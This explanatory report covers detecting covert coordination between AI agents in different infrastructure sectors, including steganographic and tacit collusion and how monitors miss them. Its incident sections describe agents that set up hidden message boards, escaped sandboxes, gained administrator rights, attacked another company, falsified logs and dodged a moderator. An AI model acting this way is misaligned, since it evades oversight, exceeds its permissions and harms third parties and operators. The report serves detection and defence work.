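# Detecting covert coordination between AI systems in separate critical infrastructure sectors

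## What covert coordination is and what a detector must decide

Covert coordination between AI systems happens when two or more of them make their actions depend on each other in a way that the organisations running them did not authorise and cannot easily see. Critical infrastructure includes power, finance, communications, defence and the other services a society cannot do without for long. For example, an energy trading company might run an AI system that buys and sells electricity for the coming day, while a grid company runs another that decides which power stations generate and how much capacity they hold in reserve. Both systems read the market price, which the trading system's orders move, and a public bulletin of reserve levels, which the grid system updates. Over some weeks, the trading system starts buying shortly before the grid system reduces its reserve, and the grid system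 starts timing those reductions to the orders. Nobody at either company asked for this, and an engineer who reads only one company's log would see nothing wrong, because every order stays within its limit and every dispatch decision stays within tolerance.

The example is invented. As of December 2026, there is no known public case of AI systems in different infrastructure sectors coordinating covertly. The closest recorded events, from 2026, involved a single developer's systems and no infrastructure sector. For instance, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents roughly 18,000 posts by systems that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Both halves of the example do have counterparts. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted that groups of AI agents already traded million-dollar assets, and expected such agents to spread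 to energy management and transport networks. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), the head of the industrial-security company Dragos, describes early adopters exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act towards a goal over many steps. Its operator is the organisation that runs it, such as a bank, a grid company, a ministry or a telecoms carrier. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and one developer may supply operators in several sectors. A shared resource is something that one system can change and another can observe, such as the price feed or the bulletin in the example. A channel is any route by which information passes from one system to another, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose.

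### Telling it apart from its lookalikes

An investigator who compares the two companies' logs sees only that their activity is correlated, which could have several ordinary causes.

Two companies may have agreed to let their AI systems coordinate. Grid companies pay factories and battery owners to change their consumption on request, so dependence between two firms' systems is often intended. Checking the contract settles most of these cases, although an agent can go further than its contract allows.

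Much more often, something acts on both systems at once and their behaviour is only correlated. A cold evening raises demand, the price climbs, and both agents respond to it without either responding to the other. The common cause can also be inside the agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes firms whose agents, trained on overlapping data and similar foundation models, converge on similar strategies without collaborating. Model lineage, the chain of base model, fine-tuning and training data from which a deployed model descends, matters in such cases. The test that separates correlation from coordination is a counterfactual: if the grid agent had acted differently that evening, with the same weather and news, would the trading agent have acted differently too? Investigators can seldom answer this directly from ordinary logs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)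 makes a similar distinction for breakdowns. Several services can fail under the same conditions because they share a weakness, or one failing service can cause the next to fail, and their failing together does not show which happened.

An intruder who has broken into both companies and steers both agents also creates a real dependence between them, and a statistical test would be right to flag it. But the intruder is only using the agents, so the remedy is to remove the intruder. Investigators will need login records and traces of injected commands to recognise this case, because better statistics will not help.

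The definition deliberately leaves out intention. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, likewise use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming anything about what the agents understand. "Collusion" is the usual term in the research literature, but Hammond and colleagues reserve it for cooperation in settings where people want competition, above all markets. A trading company and a grid company are not rivals, so results from simulated price wars apply only partly to infrastructure.

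### Three forms and the evidence each leaves

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, sorts collusion by what an overseer could hope to find.

In the simplest form the agreement is visible in the words. One agent proposes a price or a time, the other accepts, and the transcript is the evidence. Reid and colleagues consider this the easiest form to catch by watching communications. They add a warning to developers and operators: an agent optimised against the monitor's verdict has an incentive to find a less visible way of doing the same thing. (A monitor is any person, program or model that inspects messages, actions or a model's internals for signs of coordination.)

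Agents can also use a private channel. In Denamganaï's simulated market, two sellers share a convention under which the first letter of one seller's message tells the other whether to hold or lower its price, while everybody else reads an ordinary remark about the market. Hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary is called steganography, and the timing of an order or the choice of a bid can also carry the message. The message itself may reveal nothing, so the evidence has to come from how the recipient reacts. The partner reacts to the exact wording, while an uninvolved agent put in the partner's place reacts only to the meaning. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs test environments in which the hidden content is typically one to three bits per round, enough to name the next winner of an auction. Ghanem also argues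 that a slow enough channel escapes any test of outward behaviour.

The hardest form to detect needs no messages, because the agents' incentives can produce it. Two sellers given a bonus on their combined profit can both hold prices up while their messages stay neutral. Incentives can also align without a joint bonus, as when each pricing agent notices that rivals match every cut, concludes that cutting is pointless, and stops. This is tacit coordination, in which systems reach matching actions without any message because each predicts what the other will do. Investigators have no transcript to read and no suspicious reaction to a phrase to observe, so they must rely on the pattern of outcomes across many systems and whatever they can learn about the agents' rewards, instructions and lineage. According to Denamganaï, neither the message monitor nor the reaction test can detect this form.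 Reid and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, since an agent's written reasoning may spell out the logic and a marketplace can look for matching price rises. But the operator holds that reasoning and may be earning money from the arrangement.

### Why separate sectors are harder than one company's fleet

A company that runs every agent involved can read all the logs, replay a suspicious episode, look inside the models and shut everything down, but its supervision can still fail. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 United Nations brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that OpenAI's agents communicated between May and July of that year across runs meant to stay separate.

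Most of those advantages disappear when the agents are spread across two companies in two sectors. Ghanem assumes that no organisation can look inside another's models. That rules out white-box monitoring, which uses a model's internal activations, and leaves black-box monitoring, which uses only outputs and actions. Ghanem still assumes a shared platform, such as a procurement market, where a monitor can watch at least some of the agents from each side. The trading company and the grid company have no such platform. The exchange operator sees orders and the grid company sees dispatch decisions, but nobody is responsible for comparing them.

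The companies also cannot easily share records, because a trading company's positions are valuable to its rivals and a grid company's switching history would help a saboteur. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the record of a workshop with US infrastructure sectors, reports well-established channels for sharing cybersecurity information but no equivalent for AI. The UN panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

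Operators may not know what they have in common. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a sector that builds many services on the same few external models, creating a shared dependency that no individual firm can see. The developer of a shared model might see both companies' activity if they both use its hosted service, but not if they run downloaded weights on their own machines.

Operators may also have little reason to look for collusion. Most AI failures hurt the operator, but Reid and colleagues observe that collusion usually benefits the operator at customers' expense. In the opening example, the trading company's profits rise, and rising profits rarely trigger an internal investigation.

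### Reading a detector's results

A detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. That choice starts from the null hypothesis that the two systems being tested are not covertly coordinating, and that anything their logs share comes from weather, prices, common data and chance. The test measures how surprising the logs would be if the null hypothesis were true. Failing to reject it does not rule out coordination, because the test may have been too weak to detect it.

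Suppose a regulator compares each of 100 trading agents with each of 100 grid agents, and 10 of the 10,000 pairs coordinate. The counts below are made up, but their proportions are typical of the problem.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coordinating pairs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent pairs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| All pairs | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate, written α, is the share of innocent pairs that the test flags, here 100 out of 9,990, or 1%. The true-positive rate, also called the test's power, is the share of coordinating pairs that it flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Only about one in 13 of the 108 alarms the regulator has to investigate is real, because innocent pairs are so numerous that even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Lowering α to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 10, but the test would miss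 more of the real cases. Ghanem proposes to judge detectors at these two values of α.

Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random coordinating pair above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If each of the 10 coordinating pairs scores higher than 95% of the innocent pairs and lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. But about 500 innocent pairs then score above every coordinating pair, so at α = 1% the regulator catches none of the 10.

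Two monitors failed in opposite ways in Denamganaï's experiment, which simulated 50 markets, 40 with some form of collusion and 10 without. A monitor that read only one seller's messages reported no collusion in any market, so it made no false accusations but missed all 40 cases, even where the seller openly stated its intention to collude. Another monitor read every seller's messages and wrongly flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion.

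Both rates are hard to estimate for infrastructure. Ghanem uses control episodes, which are runs known to be innocent, and sets the threshold at the score that only a share α of them exceeds. Real grid and trading records aren't known to be innocent, and if they already contain undetected coordination, the threshold will be too high. The true-positive rate is even harder to estimate because there is no known cross-sector case to test against. Researchers can only estimate it from staged cases, and Ghanem warns that agents told to collude may be easier to catch than agents that drift into collusion.

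### How urgent the problem is

Researchers who call for work on this now base their case on how agents behave in groups. Hammond and colleagues name collusion as one of three basic ways multi-agent systems fail, next to miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate) and conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate). They classify these failures by incentives and do not rank them by likelihood. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, adds that nobody can predict covert collusion by analysing agents one at a time, which is how companies mostly test them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) calls an increase in real-world interactions between agents imminent. Hammond and colleagues also cite older evidence from German petrol stations, where the spread of price-setting algorithms raised margins in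 local markets with competing sellers. The 2026 incidents added cases among far more sophisticated systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes, for example, agents that became more capable by using exploits other agents had posted.

People who defend infrastructure tend to worry about human attackers. Lee reports that one state-linked group spent months mapping the control loops of US infrastructure, and that another struck Poland's distributed energy systems in December 2025. Lee's company sells monitoring for such systems, but the concern long predates its 2026 report. Several participants in the workshop that Crichton and colleagues describe were already worried about attackers using AI to map networks and find new ways in. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) supports that worry.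 It reports a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models got from a breach at the network's edge to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Attackers may not need AI, however. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (Machine, 2026) contrasts the agents' message board with the sabotage of a substation near Cologne, which knocked 4,200 megawatts of generation offline, though the wider electricity supply stayed stable.

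Others expect trouble to come from ordinary failures, with no attacker or coordination. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, models a fleet of agents built on one foundation model. Each agent makes some errors of its own and inherits others from the model. Adding agents averages out their individual errors but not the inherited ones, so expected losses in the worst cases never fall below a certain level, however large the fleet.

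The defenders are clearly right about recorded damage, since human attackers have hit power systems and, as far as anyone knows, covertly coordinating agents have not. Hammond and colleagues concede that most work on AI collusion is speculative or confined to simple settings. The better argument for starting early is that a test for unusual dependence needs records of usual behaviour, which nobody can collect after the event. The lack of known cases is also less reassuring because, by Lee's own account, too many industrial operators cannot work out what happened, when or why after something goes wrong.

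## Recorded cases of AI agents coordinating without permission

The fullest record of AI agents coordinating against their developer's wishes comes from OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, agents that the company meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a shared internal service. In July several hundred of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for what its staff saw and how they responded, so the case can be read as a test of detection. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, give a second account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on agents' messages and transcripts they studied at OpenAI's offices. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI's own account is the only evidence for almost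 everything earlier.

### What OpenAI saw and what it did

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate each agent from the others and, in many cases, from the internet. Agents still need to install software, so the company gave them access to an internal repository of software packages. Many agents used the same login, and the repository did not hide one user's activity from another, which made it a shared resource.

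On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared login already allowed agents to write to the repository, so none of this required a break-in. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the repository, partly using information from the board.

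| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report lists none |
| 27 June | A security tool flags a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services answer | Responders trace it to a test and recognise the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
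| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks out the repository | Responders find that agents hold administrator rights, rebuild the repository and withdraw the shared login; testing resumes on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion affects its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual identity-related requests connected with the repository | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later |
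| 20 July | Credentials and a hostname match across the two companies' evidence | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the test completely; it goes public on 21 July |

The entry for 27 June is the most troubling, because the responders had the right explanation. They knew that agents were using the repository as an improvised message board and a route into the network, and which test the agents came from, but they lacked a reason to treat this as serious. The agents had gained administrator rights over the repository only the day before, and responders did not discover that until 5 July.

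In July, staff treated the incident as a compromised server. They blocked the routes that the agents had exploited, and the rebuild wiped the messages from the live system. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp that the board existed or what it meant. The repair closed one channel but left the agents just as ready to look for another. On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents were exchanging messages again, this time through folder names.

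A port sweep, an outage and some odd identity requests set off the three automatic alarms, none of which was designed to detect coordination. People found the coordination while investigating those events. The trading and grid agents in the opening example never exceed a limit, so they would not have set off any of the alarms.

### How the agents organised themselves

The test behind the July events was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 of them that joined the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public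 model, with its filters against hacking requests turned off.

Most agents found the message board the same way. An agent with a task it could not solve looked for a way to cheat, tried the repository because few other tools were available, noticed traces of other agents downloading packages, and then found the messages. One agent, in its written reasoning, called the board "a covert mailbox among agents". Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. Another board had started about five hours earlier in a different part of the repository, and the agent that founded the main one did not know about it. Agents therefore invented the same channel at least twice in a day, so an investigator who finds one board should assume there are others.

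The agents then divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling each other's work, but they still had conflicts. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own task. A monitor designed only to detect agents pursuing their own reward would miss this behaviour, which is among the clearest evidence of coordination in the case.

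The attack on Hugging Face began with a misunderstanding. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the secret strings without exploiting the flaw, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not running such a check. Agents searched for ExploitGym material on Hugging Face for clues about the scorer, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them. The next morning an agent got into the company's servers, another confirmed the method, and hundreds stopped their other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

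The board was large but hardly hidden. The part of the repository that held it contained about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. The investigators' first impression was that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. The messages were in abbreviated English, and anybody who opened the folder could have understood much of what was going on. This is the simplest form of covert coordination, so the case provides little evidence of how well anyone would detect a coded signal.

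Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some log entries in about 7% of the transcripts, which gives a reason to distrust logs. These cases all occurred in small and obvious tests, and the agents aimed to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records or different periods. An investigator would be wise to obtain a copy of the log that the agent's own machine cannot alter.

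### Joining the evidence on 20 July

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer that might have lost data. Agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert of 19 July. OpenAI describes that break-in as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face attack.

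Responders then found an account on an outside storage platform where agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. This meant the companies might be investigating the same incident, although several parties can obtain the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's repository and the same outside storage account, so each company had held part of the evidence.

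The match needed no statistics because credentials and hostnames can be compared exactly. But it depended on an intrusion, which leaves such evidence behind. Two agents that coordinate through a market price leave no stolen credentials for their operators to compare.

Containment took longer than discovery. Responders disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The company has since tightened its network restrictions, and says that the monitor it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

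### The public wikis

Other agents, apparently also OpenAI's, had meanwhile been leaving each other answers on public websites while working on what appeared to be a timed web-research test. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who published the report on collusion.wiki in September 2026, found about 18,000 posts on one German wiki. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) sets out the researchers' timeline. The agents made trial edits on one wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant site for German software developers, on 24 May.

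On 2 June a wiki moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week. The wiki had seen about 20 in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. On 19 June agents detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

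Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stresses that no monitoring system caught any of this, though a human moderator did within ten days. The moderator could see only one website and had no reason to suspect anything except spam. A simple count of edits would also have raised an alarm, but the moderator would still have thought the edits were spam.

After the Hugging Face attack, the researchers wanted to know whether AI agents were active elsewhere on the internet. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website would let an agent with read-only permission write something. Its list included early wikis, and the researchers found the posts by going through the candidates. Defenders of infrastructure can do the same without waiting for an anomaly, by listing everything their agents could write to and checking whether the agents have written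 there.

Attribution was harder because the posts identified their authors as OpenAI's agents, but anyone could have written that. ICTbusiness reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses heavily, but so do many other companies. Reuters, in a report that Willison quotes, supported the attribution by citing two people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it secret. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company stayed quiet for weeks.

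Even with access to every post, outsiders could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, tell which model they ran on, or count how many there were. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names, but the agents chose those names themselves, and one agent could have used several. Willison also asks how so many agents came to pick the same obscure wiki. Training may have rewarded earlier agents for using it, so that later ones started out knowing where to go, but only OpenAI has the records to check that.

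The first count was also too low. Volunteers began finding more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and within a week the count had risen by at least 12 websites, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents*, from the security firm Zenity Labs, identifies close to 1,000 messages that the original report had missed. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*. Again, the site's operator found the activity, and the developer had not reported it.

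### Simulated missions

Controlled experiments can show whether agents will cooperate without permission. Emergence AI, which builds AI for businesses, ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. A month earlier, Tucker (2026), in *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data*, described an experiment in which agents with difficult missions forged identities, escaped their sandboxes and tried to cover it up. Both articles may rest on the same research, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

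The role of difficult missions is consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where hard tasks led agents to use the message board. But researchers who design a scenario also decide how much pressure the agents are under and what ways out they have. Such results help show what agents can do and can provide staged cases for testing a detector, but a grid company cannot use them to estimate how often its own agents would behave this way.

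### How far the cases carry over to infrastructure

Hugging Face was a victim, and none of its own agents took part. Every agent on the board belonged to one developer, most ran on a single model, and all the July agents were working on the same benchmark. Some had identical tasks and formed teams. Wijk and colleagues saw agents understand messages that seem too terse for a stranger to follow, perhaps because similar models on similar tasks already share most of the context. The agents were also all trying to get past the scorer. An energy trader's agent and a grid company's agent would have less in common, unless both ran on the same model.

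The wikis come closer to the cross-sector problem because a public page is open to any agent with web access, whoever operates it. A second company's agents could have read the posts on DSEWiki and replied. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among agents from companies other than OpenAI.

OpenAI's main reassurance is that it ran these tests without the safeguards its customers get. In preliminary experiments, the company found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. This is probably the best reason to expect fewer such attacks from commercial agents. However, the experiments measured break-ins and did not directly measure note-passing, which at first required no break-in. A 100-fold reduction would also still leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July one agent's discovery was enough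 to bring in hundreds. An operator running downloaded weights with its own instructions would not have OpenAI's production setup.

The tasks were also unusual. No model had solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test, yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. Operators can act on this because they choose the goals and time limits, but real operations also produce impossible instructions. For example, a grid agent might be told to keep reserves above one level and costs below another on a day when it cannot do both.

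More worryingly, nobody had told the agents to work together, and they had not arranged to do so beforehand. They found one another through a service for installing software. But OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, partly while the first board was in use. The company's later review found that agents had occasionally improvised channels during training and that training had then reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This is a concern for infrastructure because a model keeps the habits it acquires in training, so operators in two sectors could both receive a model with this habit without knowing.

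The agents could also coordinate without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. An investigator who compared only systems that were active at the same time would have missed the connection between the two groups.

The misread signals are the part of this case most relevant to detecting coordination across sectors. On 27 June OpenAI's responders could read the messages, knew which test had produced them and had the power to stop it. They let the test run, and the company didn't begin to shut it down until 22 days later. A bank or a grid company would see at most one side of the exchange, and would first have to persuade a firm in another sector that there was something to investigate.

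## Mapping the links between AI systems in different sectors

In July 2026, OpenAI's responders could inspect the one repository that connected the company's agents. Nobody has a list of the connections between a bank's AI systems and a grid company's, so investigators would not know where to look. Somebody has to draw up that list before an incident, starting with which AI systems each sector runs and how freely they act.

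### What AI does in each sector

In finance, people still make most of the decisions. The main evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms make little use of AI for autonomous trading. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Financial Times coverage, reports that 80% of firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades in the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, so 2% is roughly two firms, and all the answers were self-reported.

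Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, uses an AI system that acts on live orders, but only to adjust how long they wait before they can trade halfway between the best buying and selling prices. The customer still chooses what to buy or sell. The SEC, the US securities regulator, approved the variable waiting time in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023). Basar (2024), in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*, calls it the first AI-powered order type that the SEC approved, and reports that Nasdaq completed the rollout in the second quarter of 2024. The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that AI systems will do more than this, because firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

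The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) describes "auto-bidding" in electricity markets, where an algorithm with pre-set rules decides at least one part of a bid, such as its timing, price or capacity, with little or no human intervention. In Australia's National Electricity Market, this software now makes the vast majority of rebids (changes to an existing bid) from batteries and renewable generators. Some arrangements send bids straight to the market operator without giving the plant's owner a chance to check them, which the regulator considers riskier. Not all auto-bidding is AI, since a simple rule about when to discharge a battery also counts, but the regulator's consultation on rebidding treats it as part of the use of AI, according to a summary by the law firm Ashurst (2026).

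AI is used more cautiously in control rooms than in markets. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro (2026) describes a group of AI agents at California ISO, the state's main grid operator. Khuhro works for the vendor, OATI, so this is a favourable account. Every night, the agents take under eight minutes to analyse more than 500 requests to take equipment out of service the next day. One agent writes the nightly reports, another answers questions about procedures, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers have final authority, but a map should still include such a system because its advice affects what they approve.

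Anyone mapping communications and defence would have to begin by asking the operators. Communications companies took part in the 2024 workshop that Crichton and colleagues describe, but the resulting catalogue of AI uses covers only finance, water and energy. Even for those sectors, the researchers sometimes could not tell whether a use involved generative AI or older methods, or whether anybody had put it into practice. In defence, Schroeder de Witt lists autonomous cyber-defence systems that coordinate their responses to attacks as one setting where agents already interact, and expects coordinated drone swarms in the near future. A map would also need the names of the operators and the rules on human approval, which that list does not include.

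When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one deliberately link agents across several business functions. But they note that agents working for different people in the same company may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A map of only deliberate connections would miss these interactions.

### Drawing the map

Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both read and write. Mapping applies this definition systematically:

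1. List every AI system in the sectors concerned, with its operator and the actions it may take without human approval.
2. For each system, list every resource it can change and every resource it can observe. Side effects count, such as a download that appears in a usage record other customers can see.
3. Draw a link from system A to system B wherever A can change something that B observes. A link from B to A needs its own evidence.
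4. For each link, record who logs the changes, who logs the reading, how long they keep the logs, and whether the logs show which system acted.

Step 2 takes the most work, but it is much quicker than checking pairs of systems. For 100 systems and 30 resources, it takes 6,000 yes-or-no answers, because each system is checked for whether it can change each resource and whether it can observe it. Checking each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of systems against each resource would take 297,000 answers.

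Mappers are most likely to skip step 4. Login records are little help when many agents share a login, as OpenAI's did. The Australian Energy Regulator suggests a better standard for automated bids, which is to keep system logs that capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of every bidding decision. The inputs and outputs show what the system observed and changed, so a company that keeps these logs already has much of its half of the map for that market. The regulator does not require this particular form of record.

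The main kinds of shared resource differ in who holds the evidence:

| Shared resource | How one system changes it | How another observes it | Who probably has a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and software services | Uploads a file, creates a folder, uses up capacity | Lists or downloads files, notices a delay | The service provider |
| Agent-to-agent protocols | Sends a request | Receives the request | Both operators |
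| Public web pages | Edits a page or posts a comment | Reads the page | The website's owner |
| Market prices | Places or withdraws an order | Reads the price feed | The exchange or market operator |
| Grid and network measurements | Changes load, generation or data traffic | Reads voltage, frequency or delay | The grid or telecoms company |
| Common vendors | Gives data to the vendor's system | Receives output that the data has influenced | The vendor |

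Links through agent-to-agent protocols are probably the easiest to map because somebody has to set up the connection. Khuhro reports a design by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, in which grid agents coordinate through such protocols. The agents also run conventional power-flow software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Links through public web pages are much harder to map because the only complete log may belong to a volunteer who runs a wiki.

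Vendors shared by many firms need closer examination. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of the financial firms surveyed. These providers also want energy customers. Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) suggest a control-room assistant and energy-trading agents as uses of AI in grid management. These are only suggestions, but one cloud company could plausibly host both the trading system and the grid system from the opening example.

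To show that a shared vendor links two systems, the mapper has to find something specific that one customer can change and another can observe, such as a queue or a shared file store. A cloud provider, for example, may keep its customers completely separate. A bidding service that works for several generators deserves more suspicion, because it may hold all their plans. The Australian regulator expects such a service to base each client's bids on that client's own plant and commercial aims, and points out that bid rigging can be a crime. The mapper should therefore check whether one client's data can influence another client's bids.

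### An example with four systems

Suppose a defender wants to map the links between four AI systems. The grid system schedules generation and reserves, and the trading system buys and sells power. The telecoms system manages a mobile network and checks the power price to decide when to charge its backup batteries. The defence system plans deliveries of spare parts and controls no equipment. All four get their software from one repository, and at first all four can also write to it.

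| Resource | Grid | Trading | Telecoms | Defence | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Repository, open to writing | Changes and observes | Changes and observes | Changes and observes | Changes and observes | 12 |
| Repository, read-only | Observes | Observes | Observes | Observes | 0 |
| Power price | Changes and observes | Changes and observes | Observes | Neither | 4 |

Four systems have 12 possible directed links, because each system could affect the other three. If *m* systems can change a resource, *r* can observe it and *b* can do both, the resource creates *m* × *r* − *b* links. Subtracting *b* removes links from a system to itself. All four systems can change and observe the open repository, so it creates 4 × 4 − 4 = 12 links. Two systems can change the power price and three, including those two, can observe it, so it creates 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 links.

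Making the repository read-only leaves the four links that run through the price: grid to trading, trading to grid, grid to telecoms and trading to telecoms. Only the grid and trading systems can affect each other. The telecoms system could follow a signal in the price but could not reply through it, so it could not coordinate fully with either of them unless it had another way to reply. The defence system has no links left.

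The four remaining links can also carry much less information. A repository can hold whole documents, whereas a signal sent through the price is mixed with the effects of thousands of other orders. But a few bits can be enough, as in Ghanem's test environments, so a mapper should not delete a link just because it has low capacity.

### Links that nobody can switch off

A grid company's decisions affect the price of power, and the company cannot block this link the way an operator can make a repository read-only. Electricity markets accept the cheapest offers first and usually pay every accepted seller the price of the last offer needed. When a large customer increases its load, the market may need a more expensive power station, which raises the price for everybody. Every system that reads the price can then indirectly observe what the customer did.

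The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) notes that batteries are still a small share of generation but increasingly influence the evening price, and that their bids to buy power for charging increasingly set the daytime price. The example assumed that the telecoms company's batteries were too small to move the price. If the company installs enough of them, the telecoms system can send signals through the price as well as receive them, and the price creates 3 × 3 − 3 = 6 links without anyone connecting new software.

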